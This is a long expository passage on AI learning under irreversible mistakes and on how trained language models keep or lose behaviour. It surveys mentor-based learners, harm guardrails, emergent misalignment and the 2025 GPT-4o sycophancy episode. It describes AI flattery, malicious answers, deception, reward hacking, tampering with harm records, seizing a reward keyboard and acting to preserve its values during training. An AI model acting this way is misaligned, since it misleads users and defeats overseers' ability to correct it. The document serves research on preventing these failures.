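A learner that maximised information would ask about the seat. He and Dragan's stated objective is good performance after deployment, but they use information gain as a substitute because the robot doesn't know which environments it will face. A learner with a rough idea of what it will face can compare the decisions it would make after each possible answer, then choose the question for which the differences between those decisions matter most. It also has to ask early enough to use the answer, for example by asking about lava before driving into it.

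## What if a mistake made while learning cannot be undone?

A robot that drives into lava may learn exactly how bad its designer considers lava, but it can no longer act on that knowledge. Most guarantees for learning algorithms don't cover such cases. Under these guarantees, average regret shrinks towards zero with experience, which is possible only if no single mistake keeps reducing reward forever.

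Suppose a robot delivers one parcel a day for Alice, and each delivery is worth 1. It can leave its depot by either of two bridges. One is sound and the other will collapse, but the robot can't tell which is which.

If someone can pull the robot out of the river and repair everything overnight, it loses at most one delivery while finding out. Its average regret is then at most 0.01 a day over 100 days, and 0.001 over 1,000 days.

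Suppose nobody can rescue the robot, and let *p* be the probability that it tries the left bridge first. Over *T* days, it makes on average *pT* deliveries if the left bridge is sound and (1 − *p*)*T* if the right one is. These add up to *T*, so at least one of them is no more than *T*/2. Whatever *p* is, the robot's average regret is therefore at least half a delivery a day in one of the two cases, however long *T* is. Staying in the depot is no better, since the robot then delivers nothing.

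As soon as the robot falls, it knows for certain which bridge was sound. It isn't locked in, because it now holds the right hypothesis, but it will never deliver another parcel. The same can happen when the uncertainty is about values. An assistant may know exactly what deleting each of two folders would do, and be unsure only which one Alice would hate to lose. If it deletes the wrong one, her reaction corrects its beliefs but doesn't restore her photographs.

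*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses an example like the two bridges and describes how theorists usually avoid the problem. Some assume that the environment contains no traps, which are states that permanently rule out a good long-run reward. Others divide learning into episodes and return the learner to the start after each one, or judge each episode only against what was still achievable after earlier mistakes. By that last standard, a robot lying in the river incurs no further regret, because all its remaining options are equally good. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed to meet such standards in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

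Designers could instead tell the robot which bridge is sound. People usually know what they need to know for tasks they can do themselves, but much of that knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down formally. Kosoy therefore lets the learner hand some decisions to a trusted person, whom she calls an "advisor" and later authors call a "mentor".

### Learning from what a mentor is willing to do

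In every state, Kosoy's mentor must never take an action that lowers the best achievable long-run reward, and she must have at least some small probability of taking the best action. A mentor who takes the best action one time in a hundred is good enough, provided that her other actions never lower that reward.

The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and the mentor's behavior. It uses a form of Thompson sampling that draws a new hypothesis only occasionally. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis still on the list implies that the mentor would sometimes take it. If so, the action must be safe. Otherwise, the learner lets the mentor act and watches.

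The robot has two hypotheses. Either the left bridge is sound and the mentor always uses it, or the right bridge is sound and she always uses that one. Whichever hypothesis the robot draws, the other implies that the mentor would never use the bridge the robot is about to cross, so the robot hands control to her. Once it has seen her cross, it never needs to ask again.

With a longer list, the learner has to drop hypotheses whose probability falls below some threshold. Otherwise a single far-fetched hypothesis could make it hand over forever. The learner then risks dropping the true hypothesis, but with 100 hypotheses and a threshold of 0.01%, the probability of this is at most about 1%.

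Kosoy proves that if the learner plans about *H* steps ahead, its total regret grows no faster than *H*^(3/4) and the number of handovers no faster than about *H*^(1/4). When *H* becomes 10,000 times larger, the limit on handovers rises tenfold and the limit on average regret per step falls to a tenth. The learner must know *H* in advance, and the limit on regret also grows roughly as the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5. The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. It does not assume that similar situations call for similar actions, so the learner can apply what it learns in one state to another only if its hypotheses link the two.

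### A pessimist who respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of world-models, which can include every computable environment. Their learner takes models from most to least probable under its posterior until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest. The Lavaland robot planned for the worst case in a similar way, but it could not ask anyone for help.

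The learner decides whether to let the mentor act by sampling a world-model and a model of the mentor from its posterior, then estimating how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor acts if this estimate exceeds the learner's worst-case estimate for its own plan by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst case of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the learner eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of handing over tends to zero. In one example the learner does better, because the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two rewards and the learner comes to favour the larger one. Neither result limits how long this takes, and the total number of handovers could be unlimited. For example, a probability of 1/*t* at step *t* tends to zero, but it gives about 14 handovers on average in the first million steps, and the total keeps growing.

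Their safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any event that a program could detect with limited time and memory, the probability that the learner ever causes it for the first time is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

Here *w* is the prior probability of the true world-model, and the constant *c* is the prior probability of an altered model divided by *w*. The altered model matches the true one until the event happens, then gives zero reward forever.

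Nothing the learner sees before the event can distinguish these two models, so their relative odds stay the same until then. If β is high enough to include the altered model, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero, so the learner chooses another plan or hands control to the mentor. Under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, a similar threat keeps AIXI following a bad policy. Here, if the mentor causes the event and rewards continue, the learner can rule out the altered model.

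Designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. But if *w* is 1% and *c* is 0.001, keeping the event's probability below 1% requires a β of 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner could first watch the mentor for a long time, which would make the true model much more probable before the learner starts acting. This raises *w* but leaves *c* unchanged.

Pessimism could also discourage a learner from experimenting with its own feedback. Suppose it can't tell whether its reward is the number someone types at a keyboard or how satisfied that person is. An ordinary Bayesian learner might seize the keyboard to find out. A sufficiently pessimistic one would judge that plan by its worst case, in which the reward is the person's satisfaction and seizing the keyboard leaves them dissatisfied. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and say it needs more rigour.

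The mentor has to act safely, but she doesn't have to judge the learner's plans. This is an advantage over asking her to step in when something looks wrong, because someone who would never cause a complicated failure herself might not recognise when a machine is about to cause one.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Computing Cohen and Hutter's posterior is feasible only for very simple sets of models. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) doesn't use a posterior. In its model, the payoff at each step is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. A low average risk isn't enough, because a learner with a 99.9% chance of surviving each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

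The learner never observes these payoffs. It learns only by asking what the mentor would do, much as a value learner might learn only from demonstrations. To apply her answers elsewhere, it relies on an assumption called local generalisation. If π(*x*) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, and μ(*x*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* avoids catastrophe there, then

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi(x))-\mu(x,\pi(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

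for some constant *L*. In other words, copying what the mentor would do in a similar situation *x'* adds little risk.

This assumption isn't enough on its own. Suppose the situations lie on a line of length 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and a separate coin toss determines the safe action in each section. With *L* at 1, the wrong action can carry an average risk of 0.000025. A learner that asks 1,000 questions over a million steps must guess in at least 90% of the sections, and half its guesses will be wrong. It then takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about

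$$e^{-450{,}000\times0.000025}\approx 0.000013$$

or 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would be perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any learner whose questions become a vanishing share of its steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

They avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. One such class is rules of the form "cross only if the load is below some limit", provided that the loads don't cluster too tightly. Their learner gives more weight to policies that have agreed with the mentor's answers. It also asks for help whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. The weighting keeps mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each mistake. As the number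 of steps *T* grows, both the share of steps on which the learner asks for help and its extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, shrink to zero.

A robot that never leaves its depot avoids catastrophe but isn't useful. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that a similar learner also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor when actions have permanent effects. They compare the two from the same starting point, so if the robot falls into the river while the mentor crosses safely, every delivery the robot misses afterwards counts as lost reward.

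The proof splits the learner's regret into two parts, one from reaching worse situations than the mentor and one from acting worse than she would in the situations it reaches. Their sum is at most *T* + 1 times the bound on added risk in the catastrophe problem. Since that bound shrinks to zero, average regret does too.

The number of questions grows as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2) in the earlier paper and (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2) in the later one, where *n* is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the later rate gives:

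| Numbers describing a situation | Share of a million steps spent asking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

With ten numbers, bringing the share down to 1% would take about 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that giving the learner examples at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions.

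### Bounding the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail that blocks an AI's proposed action if it seems too likely to cause harm. The true probability of harm depends on which theory of the world is right. They compare estimating it to consulting a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is correct. The average of the members' estimates may be too low, but the highest estimate can't be lower than the correct member's.

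Theories differ in plausibility, so the guardrail needs a rule for which ones to consult. It ranks them by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

$$\alpha<\delta\times P(\text{true theory})$$

where *P* is the prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the theories kept. The observations don't have to be independent. The proof relies on the fact that evidence seldom counts heavily against the truth. The probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

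Suppose there are three theories about a proposed action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.1% |
| Second | 9.9% | 1% |
| Third | 0.1% | 60% |

The average probability of harm is about 0.25%. But if the true theory's prior was 1% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0005. The guardrail then keeps the third theory and gets a bound of 60%, so it would block the action under a 5% limit.

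A less cautious rule uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. In this example, that is the second theory, which gives a bound of 1%, so the guardrail would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues prove that this rule is eventually reliable if the observations are independent, but the proof doesn't show how much data is enough.

Both results require the true theory to have a positive prior. If its prior is zero, no α satisfies the condition. A tiny prior requires a tiny α, so the guardrail keeps more theories and is more likely to keep one that predicts disaster.

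In their experiment, an agent repeatedly chose among ten options, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. The agent started with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, so a 95% guarantee would require an α below about 0.00005, at the cautious end of the range. Even then, the guarantee would apply to each estimate, not to the total risk. If each action carried a 10% risk, an explosion would occur within the full 25 steps 93% of the time.

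Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic learner could still exploit any pattern that is at least 99% likely to be real, and that people often miss such patterns. That argument is less reassuring if safety requires a pessimism level β of 99.99999%. A mentor also has to answer in time, because waiting can have irreversible effects.

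### Whose precedent?

A learner that follows a mentor's example can learn to overlook the same risks the mentor does. Suppose the employer's travel assistant learns from a manager who, like most of the staff, prefers to fly overnight. For a colleague with a medical condition, one such flight could do permanent damage. The manager would book it without hesitation, so the assistant may learn to do the same.

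Plaut and colleagues' learner never observes payoffs, so their guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, which could include the colleague's. But it ensures only that the assistant will serve the colleague nearly as well as the manager would. If the manager puts the colleague in danger, the assistant can do so too and still have no regret. Kosoy's conditions would disqualify this manager as a mentor for the colleague, but her learner assumes those conditions hold, so it would treat the manager's booking as proof that the flight is safe.

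Plaut and colleagues say in the earlier paper that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one. This is sensible advice, but it depends on people agreeing about what counts as a catastrophe. All of these methods use a single mentor, and they don't include a way to choose that mentor when people disagree.

### Dangers that look familiar

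A learner can also fail to ask because it doesn't notice anything unusual. If ice makes the sound bridge deadly, but none of the robot's hypotheses include ice, Kosoy's method lets it cross without asking. Cohen and Hutter's answer is to consider every computable world-model, but nobody can carry out that calculation. Bengio and colleagues hope to work with partial theories, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong, so that no single theory has to describe the whole world correctly.

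Plaut and colleagues' learner must be able to tell which situations are similar, though it doesn't need a theory of the world. If the robot records its location and load but not the temperature, an icy morning can look identical to a mild one. In their own example, if the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray is wider than 3 mm, a description that treats 3 mm and 3.1 mm as nearly the same violates local generalisation. They reply that the learner doesn't need to know the right description or the constant *L*, only how far its current situation is from the nearest relevant one it has asked about. But they concede that this amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

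An action can also corrupt the evidence a learner relies on. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one about whether harm occurs and the other about whether someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, the theories make the same predictions, so data can't separate them. A sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both theories, and it can block the first attempt to tamper with the records if tampering counts as harm under the first theory. It has to act before the tampering happens, because false records would then count as evidence for the wrong theory.

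## Do trained neural networks keep early mistakes?

A Bayesian learner that gives the true reward function a prior of zero can never learn it. That result doesn't carry over directly to a chatbot, because a neural network stores millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than a probability for each reward function. Training nudges the weights towards whatever would have scored better on the latest examples, and no weight corresponds to a zero prior that later evidence can't raise. Developers can also retrain the network, restore an older copy or replace it.

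A network can still keep a mistake in several ways. The behaviour may survive training meant to stop it, as when a chatbot goes on flattering people. Or the behaviour may stop in every test while an internal tendency remains that could produce it elsewhere. Or the network may be easy to correct but stay wrong because the people running it don't notice the mistake or have no reason to fix it.

### A hundred early steps

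In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. Their algorithm stores the agent's experience and trains on it repeatedly, normally updating the network once for each new step. In one experiment, the agent collected 100 steps of experience and updated its network 100,000 times on those alone before normal training resumed. The agent still hadn't recovered almost a million steps later.

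Nobody would train a robot this way, but Nikishin and colleagues found similar problems with far less repetition. They call this the primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning.

An agent that did poorly when trained with nine updates per step had the data it needed but couldn't learn from them. A fresh copy with random weights learned quickly from the same stored experience, so the robot's bad running hadn't made that experience useless. The assistant that gave up on a new hotel, by contrast, had no more data to learn from.

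Their remedy is to periodically reset some or all of the network's layers to new random weights while keeping the stored experience. This raised average scores by 26% to 34% for three algorithms on Atari games and simulated robots, although the margins of error overlap for one of the three. Erasing the stored experience as well was very harmful. The best procedure for repeated RLHF on a small language model similarly kept every comparison and restarted the model each round.

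The robot received its true reward throughout, so it failed at earning reward, not at inferring what people wanted. A reward model trained too heavily on its first few comparisons might fail in the same way, but the experiment doesn't test that.

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) suggests that the primacy bias may be part of a wider problem called loss of plasticity, in which a network that learns one task after another gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. The paper demonstrates a severe loss over thousands of successive image-recognition tasks. It also proposes a remedy, continual backpropagation, which repeatedly resets selected parts of the network during ordinary training. A network that has lost plasticity would be slow to give up what it had learned, including any mistakes.

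The order of training data can affect language models too. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters learned English less well if they first trained on other material, such as code, mathematics or another language. A modified training method reduced the harm at every model size. However, developers usually train on English first, and the experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not their values.

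### Springing back

To build a chatbot, developers first train a network to predict an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples of how it should behave. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour when something disturbs them.

Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing data, because a model that predicts a data set well can also store it compactly. Suppose a model has learned from a large pretraining set, D₁, and a small fine-tuning set, D₂, and a little new data then disturbs it. Let ΔK be the resulting change in the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and each set. Ji and colleagues derive that the changes are inversely proportional to the sizes of the sets:

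$$|D_1|\,\Delta K_1\approx|D_2|\,\Delta K_2$$

If the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger than the fine-tuning set, the model's fit to the fine-tuning set changes about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining set. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches further under the same force.

The derivation treats the model as if it had learned from all the data at once, so the order of training doesn't affect the result. If the derivation is right, pretraining behaviour is hard to remove because there is so much pretraining data, not because it came first.

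Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The versions with the most safety training started out safest but deteriorated fastest and ended up least safe. The same pattern appeared when the models were trained on positive film reviews and then on negative ones. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

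A second experiment compared training a model forwards, on answers from a later stage of its own fine-tuning, with training it backwards, on answers from an earlier stage. Training error was lower backwards in all 27 comparisons. But some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case), and the two directions used different answers, some of which may just have been easier to predict.

This kind of persistence can undo good training as well as bad. In the conversation experiment, safety training wore off. If a developer corrects a value learner with a few thousand examples, a little unrelated training later could likewise weaken the correction. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual examples and argues that those furthest from what the aligned model would predict do the most to return it to its earlier behavior. If so, developers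 could reduce the damage by choosing later training examples carefully.

### Does the order of value training matter?

Fine-tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by training on comparisons between answers, with RLHF or DPO. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked four models through these stages by asking them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. Another model classified each answer as supporting a position, opposing it or staying neutral.

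Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions early and substantially. One model trained on real chatbot conversations became 38 percentage points more likely to give neutral answers about immigration, and most of this change came in the first tenth of training. Subsequent training on two popular sets of comparisons changed the models' positions much less. Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, although one method made supportive answers about climate change 27 points more likely.

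Bhatia and colleagues trace the difference mainly to the data. In popular preference datasets, the preferred and rejected answers differ more in style than in values, so they contain little evidence about which position people favour. When the researchers built 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite positions, DPO strongly reinforced a model's existing leaning if the pairs favoured it, and moved the model partway towards the opposite position if they favoured that instead. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF, barely changed the models' support for immigration even with these pairs. This is probably because PPO penalises a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, and weakening the penalty allowed larger changes. The penalty helps protect a chatbot from a faulty reward model, but it can also prevent training from correcting an earlier mistake.

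Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the order of the stages directly. They used the questions from US opinion surveys on which Democrats and Republicans most often disagree. They fine-tuned eleven copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of the two parties' answers. The resulting models gave the Democrats' answer between 0% and 99% of the time. They then tried to make each model neutral.

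A second round of supervised fine-tuning with nearly balanced mixtures succeeded for all eleven models. DPO with a balanced mixture barely changed the models, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of answers from the other side. Some models stayed partisan whatever the mixture if their training included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and favours those with above-average reward.

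Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO provides little training signal when nearly all the sampled answers agree. If a model gives the Republican answer 99% of the time and GRPO samples eight answers per question, all eight will be the same 92% of the time. They then earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question. The model is like an assistant that never books self-transfers and so never finds out whether Alice would like them.

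Models that gave similar answers in the end could still react differently to pressure, depending on how they had started. The table shows how often models that ended up leaning Democratic switched to the Republican answer.

| Leaning after the first stage | When a prompt told them to switch | When the experimenters shrank the weight changes from the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
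| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

The models that had started out Republican switched least in response to the prompt but most when the experimenters altered their weights. The result in the last column follows partly from the method, since shrinking the most recent changes to the weights moves a model back towards the previous stage. Further fine-tuning on Republican answers is a fairer test, and it flipped 37% of the answers of models that had started out Republican, compared with 26% for those that had always leaned Democratic. For models with three stages of training instead of two, the figures were 83% and 28%. A model can therefore keep an early leaning that its answers no longer show.

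Replacing a model may not remove its leaning either, if the new model learns from the old one's outputs. Liu and colleagues had partisan models answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary task sets, including school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the leaning in every combination tested, though none of the questions asked for opinions.

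Both studies used fairly small models and measured only the opinions the models expressed, which are a small part of what people mean by values. Bhatia and colleagues also cite Greenblatt and others, who observed a model acting to preserve its values during training.

### Misbehaviour that a few examples reversed

Some bad behaviour is easy to remove. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect from bad advice on subjects including health, law and car maintenance.

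They then fine-tuned the misaligned model on secure code. After 35 training steps on about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned, even though the original problem had come from code.

Those results make the repair look more complete than it was. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some kinds had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model given health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the model given secure code. The health advice had mostly stopped the misbehaviour from spreading to other subjects, but had done less to stop the model from writing insecure code.

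This is also a favourable case for correction. The misalignment came from a short burst of training after a long period that had produced good behaviour, so the corrective examples could build on that behaviour. If the error had been present from the start, there would have been no earlier good behaviour to build on. Wang and colleagues say that their results don't imply that light fine-tuning can fix every kind of misalignment.

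A model's state before bad training seems to matter more than the exact course of that training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task. No strong run both learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned overall. But a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

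Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for the source of the problem inside GPT-4o. This second network breaks the model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. One feature responds to text in which morally dubious characters speak. Strengthening it made the normal model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four openly available models. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening single features in well-behaved models made as many as 62% of answers misaligned, while adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate close to normal. So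 the later training that made the well-behaved models behave well had not erased what they need to imitate a villain.

### What a clean test can miss

In some of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the internal feature changed before the behaviour did. They mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions. When 5% of the examples were incorrect, the feature was already more active, but the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The score rose above zero only at 25% incorrect examples for health advice and 75% for code. This suggests developers could use such features as an early warning. But Wang and colleagues knew which misbehaviour they were looking for when they identified this feature, and finding the features behind an unknown fault would be harder.

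Two tests of the same repair can also give conflicting results. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter model that became misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The experimenters then used two methods to shift its internal activity toward honesty.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After the adjustment |
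|---|---|---|---|
| Score on an honesty test | 56.3% | 46.2% | 74.6% to 79.4% |
| Misaligned answers | 0% | 40.7% | 20.8% to 24.2% |

Anyone who ran only the honesty test would have concluded that the model was better than the original, but more than a fifth of its answers to other questions were still misaligned.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the broadest evidence of recovery. It covers ten failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. For each, a team of AI agents proposed ways to retrain a small model, tested them and kept improving the most promising ones. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on a single chip.

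Chen and colleagues checked more carefully than most that the improvements were real. For each failure, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five tests and could not see a further test. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the score on the hidden test. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced misbehaviour in nearly all the simulated conversations designed to provoke it. When the agents tried to raise the score on only one test, the improvement didn't generalise.

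The methods reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them. For example, when Chen and colleagues compared versions of the system, the full version closed 23% to 29% of the gap between the original model's score on flattery and a perfect score. In a separate trial, an agent used about 2,400 examples to retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model. The retrained model scored 65% in the simulated conversations, while the released version scored 72%.

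Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Ji and colleagues' results give some reason to worry that they may not. The method also needs a test to work towards, so it can't address a failure that nobody has thought to measure.

A hidden test helps only if it includes situations where the fault would appear. If a chatbot behaves badly in one conversation in 10,000, 1,000 random test conversations have a 90% chance of all going well, but a million conversations with the public would include about 100 bad ones. More tests would eventually reveal a fault like this, but not one that occurs only in situations the testers leave out, just as testing on CoinRun's ordinary levels could never reveal that the agent was ignoring the coin.

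### Four days in April

A fault of this sort reached the public in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

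OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy praise for a bad plan today and regret the plan next month, but the rating records only the enjoyment. These explanations are plausible, though OpenAI called its account an early assessment and did not report an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

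OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good before release, but none of the tests that decided whether to release a model measured flattery. Users in a small trial also liked the new version, but the trial could hardly have exposed the fault, since it relied on much the same kind of approval that had helped cause it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

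The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. That night, to limit the harm, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back before paying users.

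OpenAI removed the flattery by restoring earlier weights that had never had the problem, rather than by retraining the updated model, so the episode doesn't show whether the updated network would have been hard to correct. OpenAI could restore them because it had kept them and the fault was obvious within days. If the flattery had been subtler, or had developed over many updates, users might have kept approving of it, and OpenAI might have had no clearly better version to restore.

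Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. It also conceded that its tests will miss some problems, which will come to light only once people are using the model.
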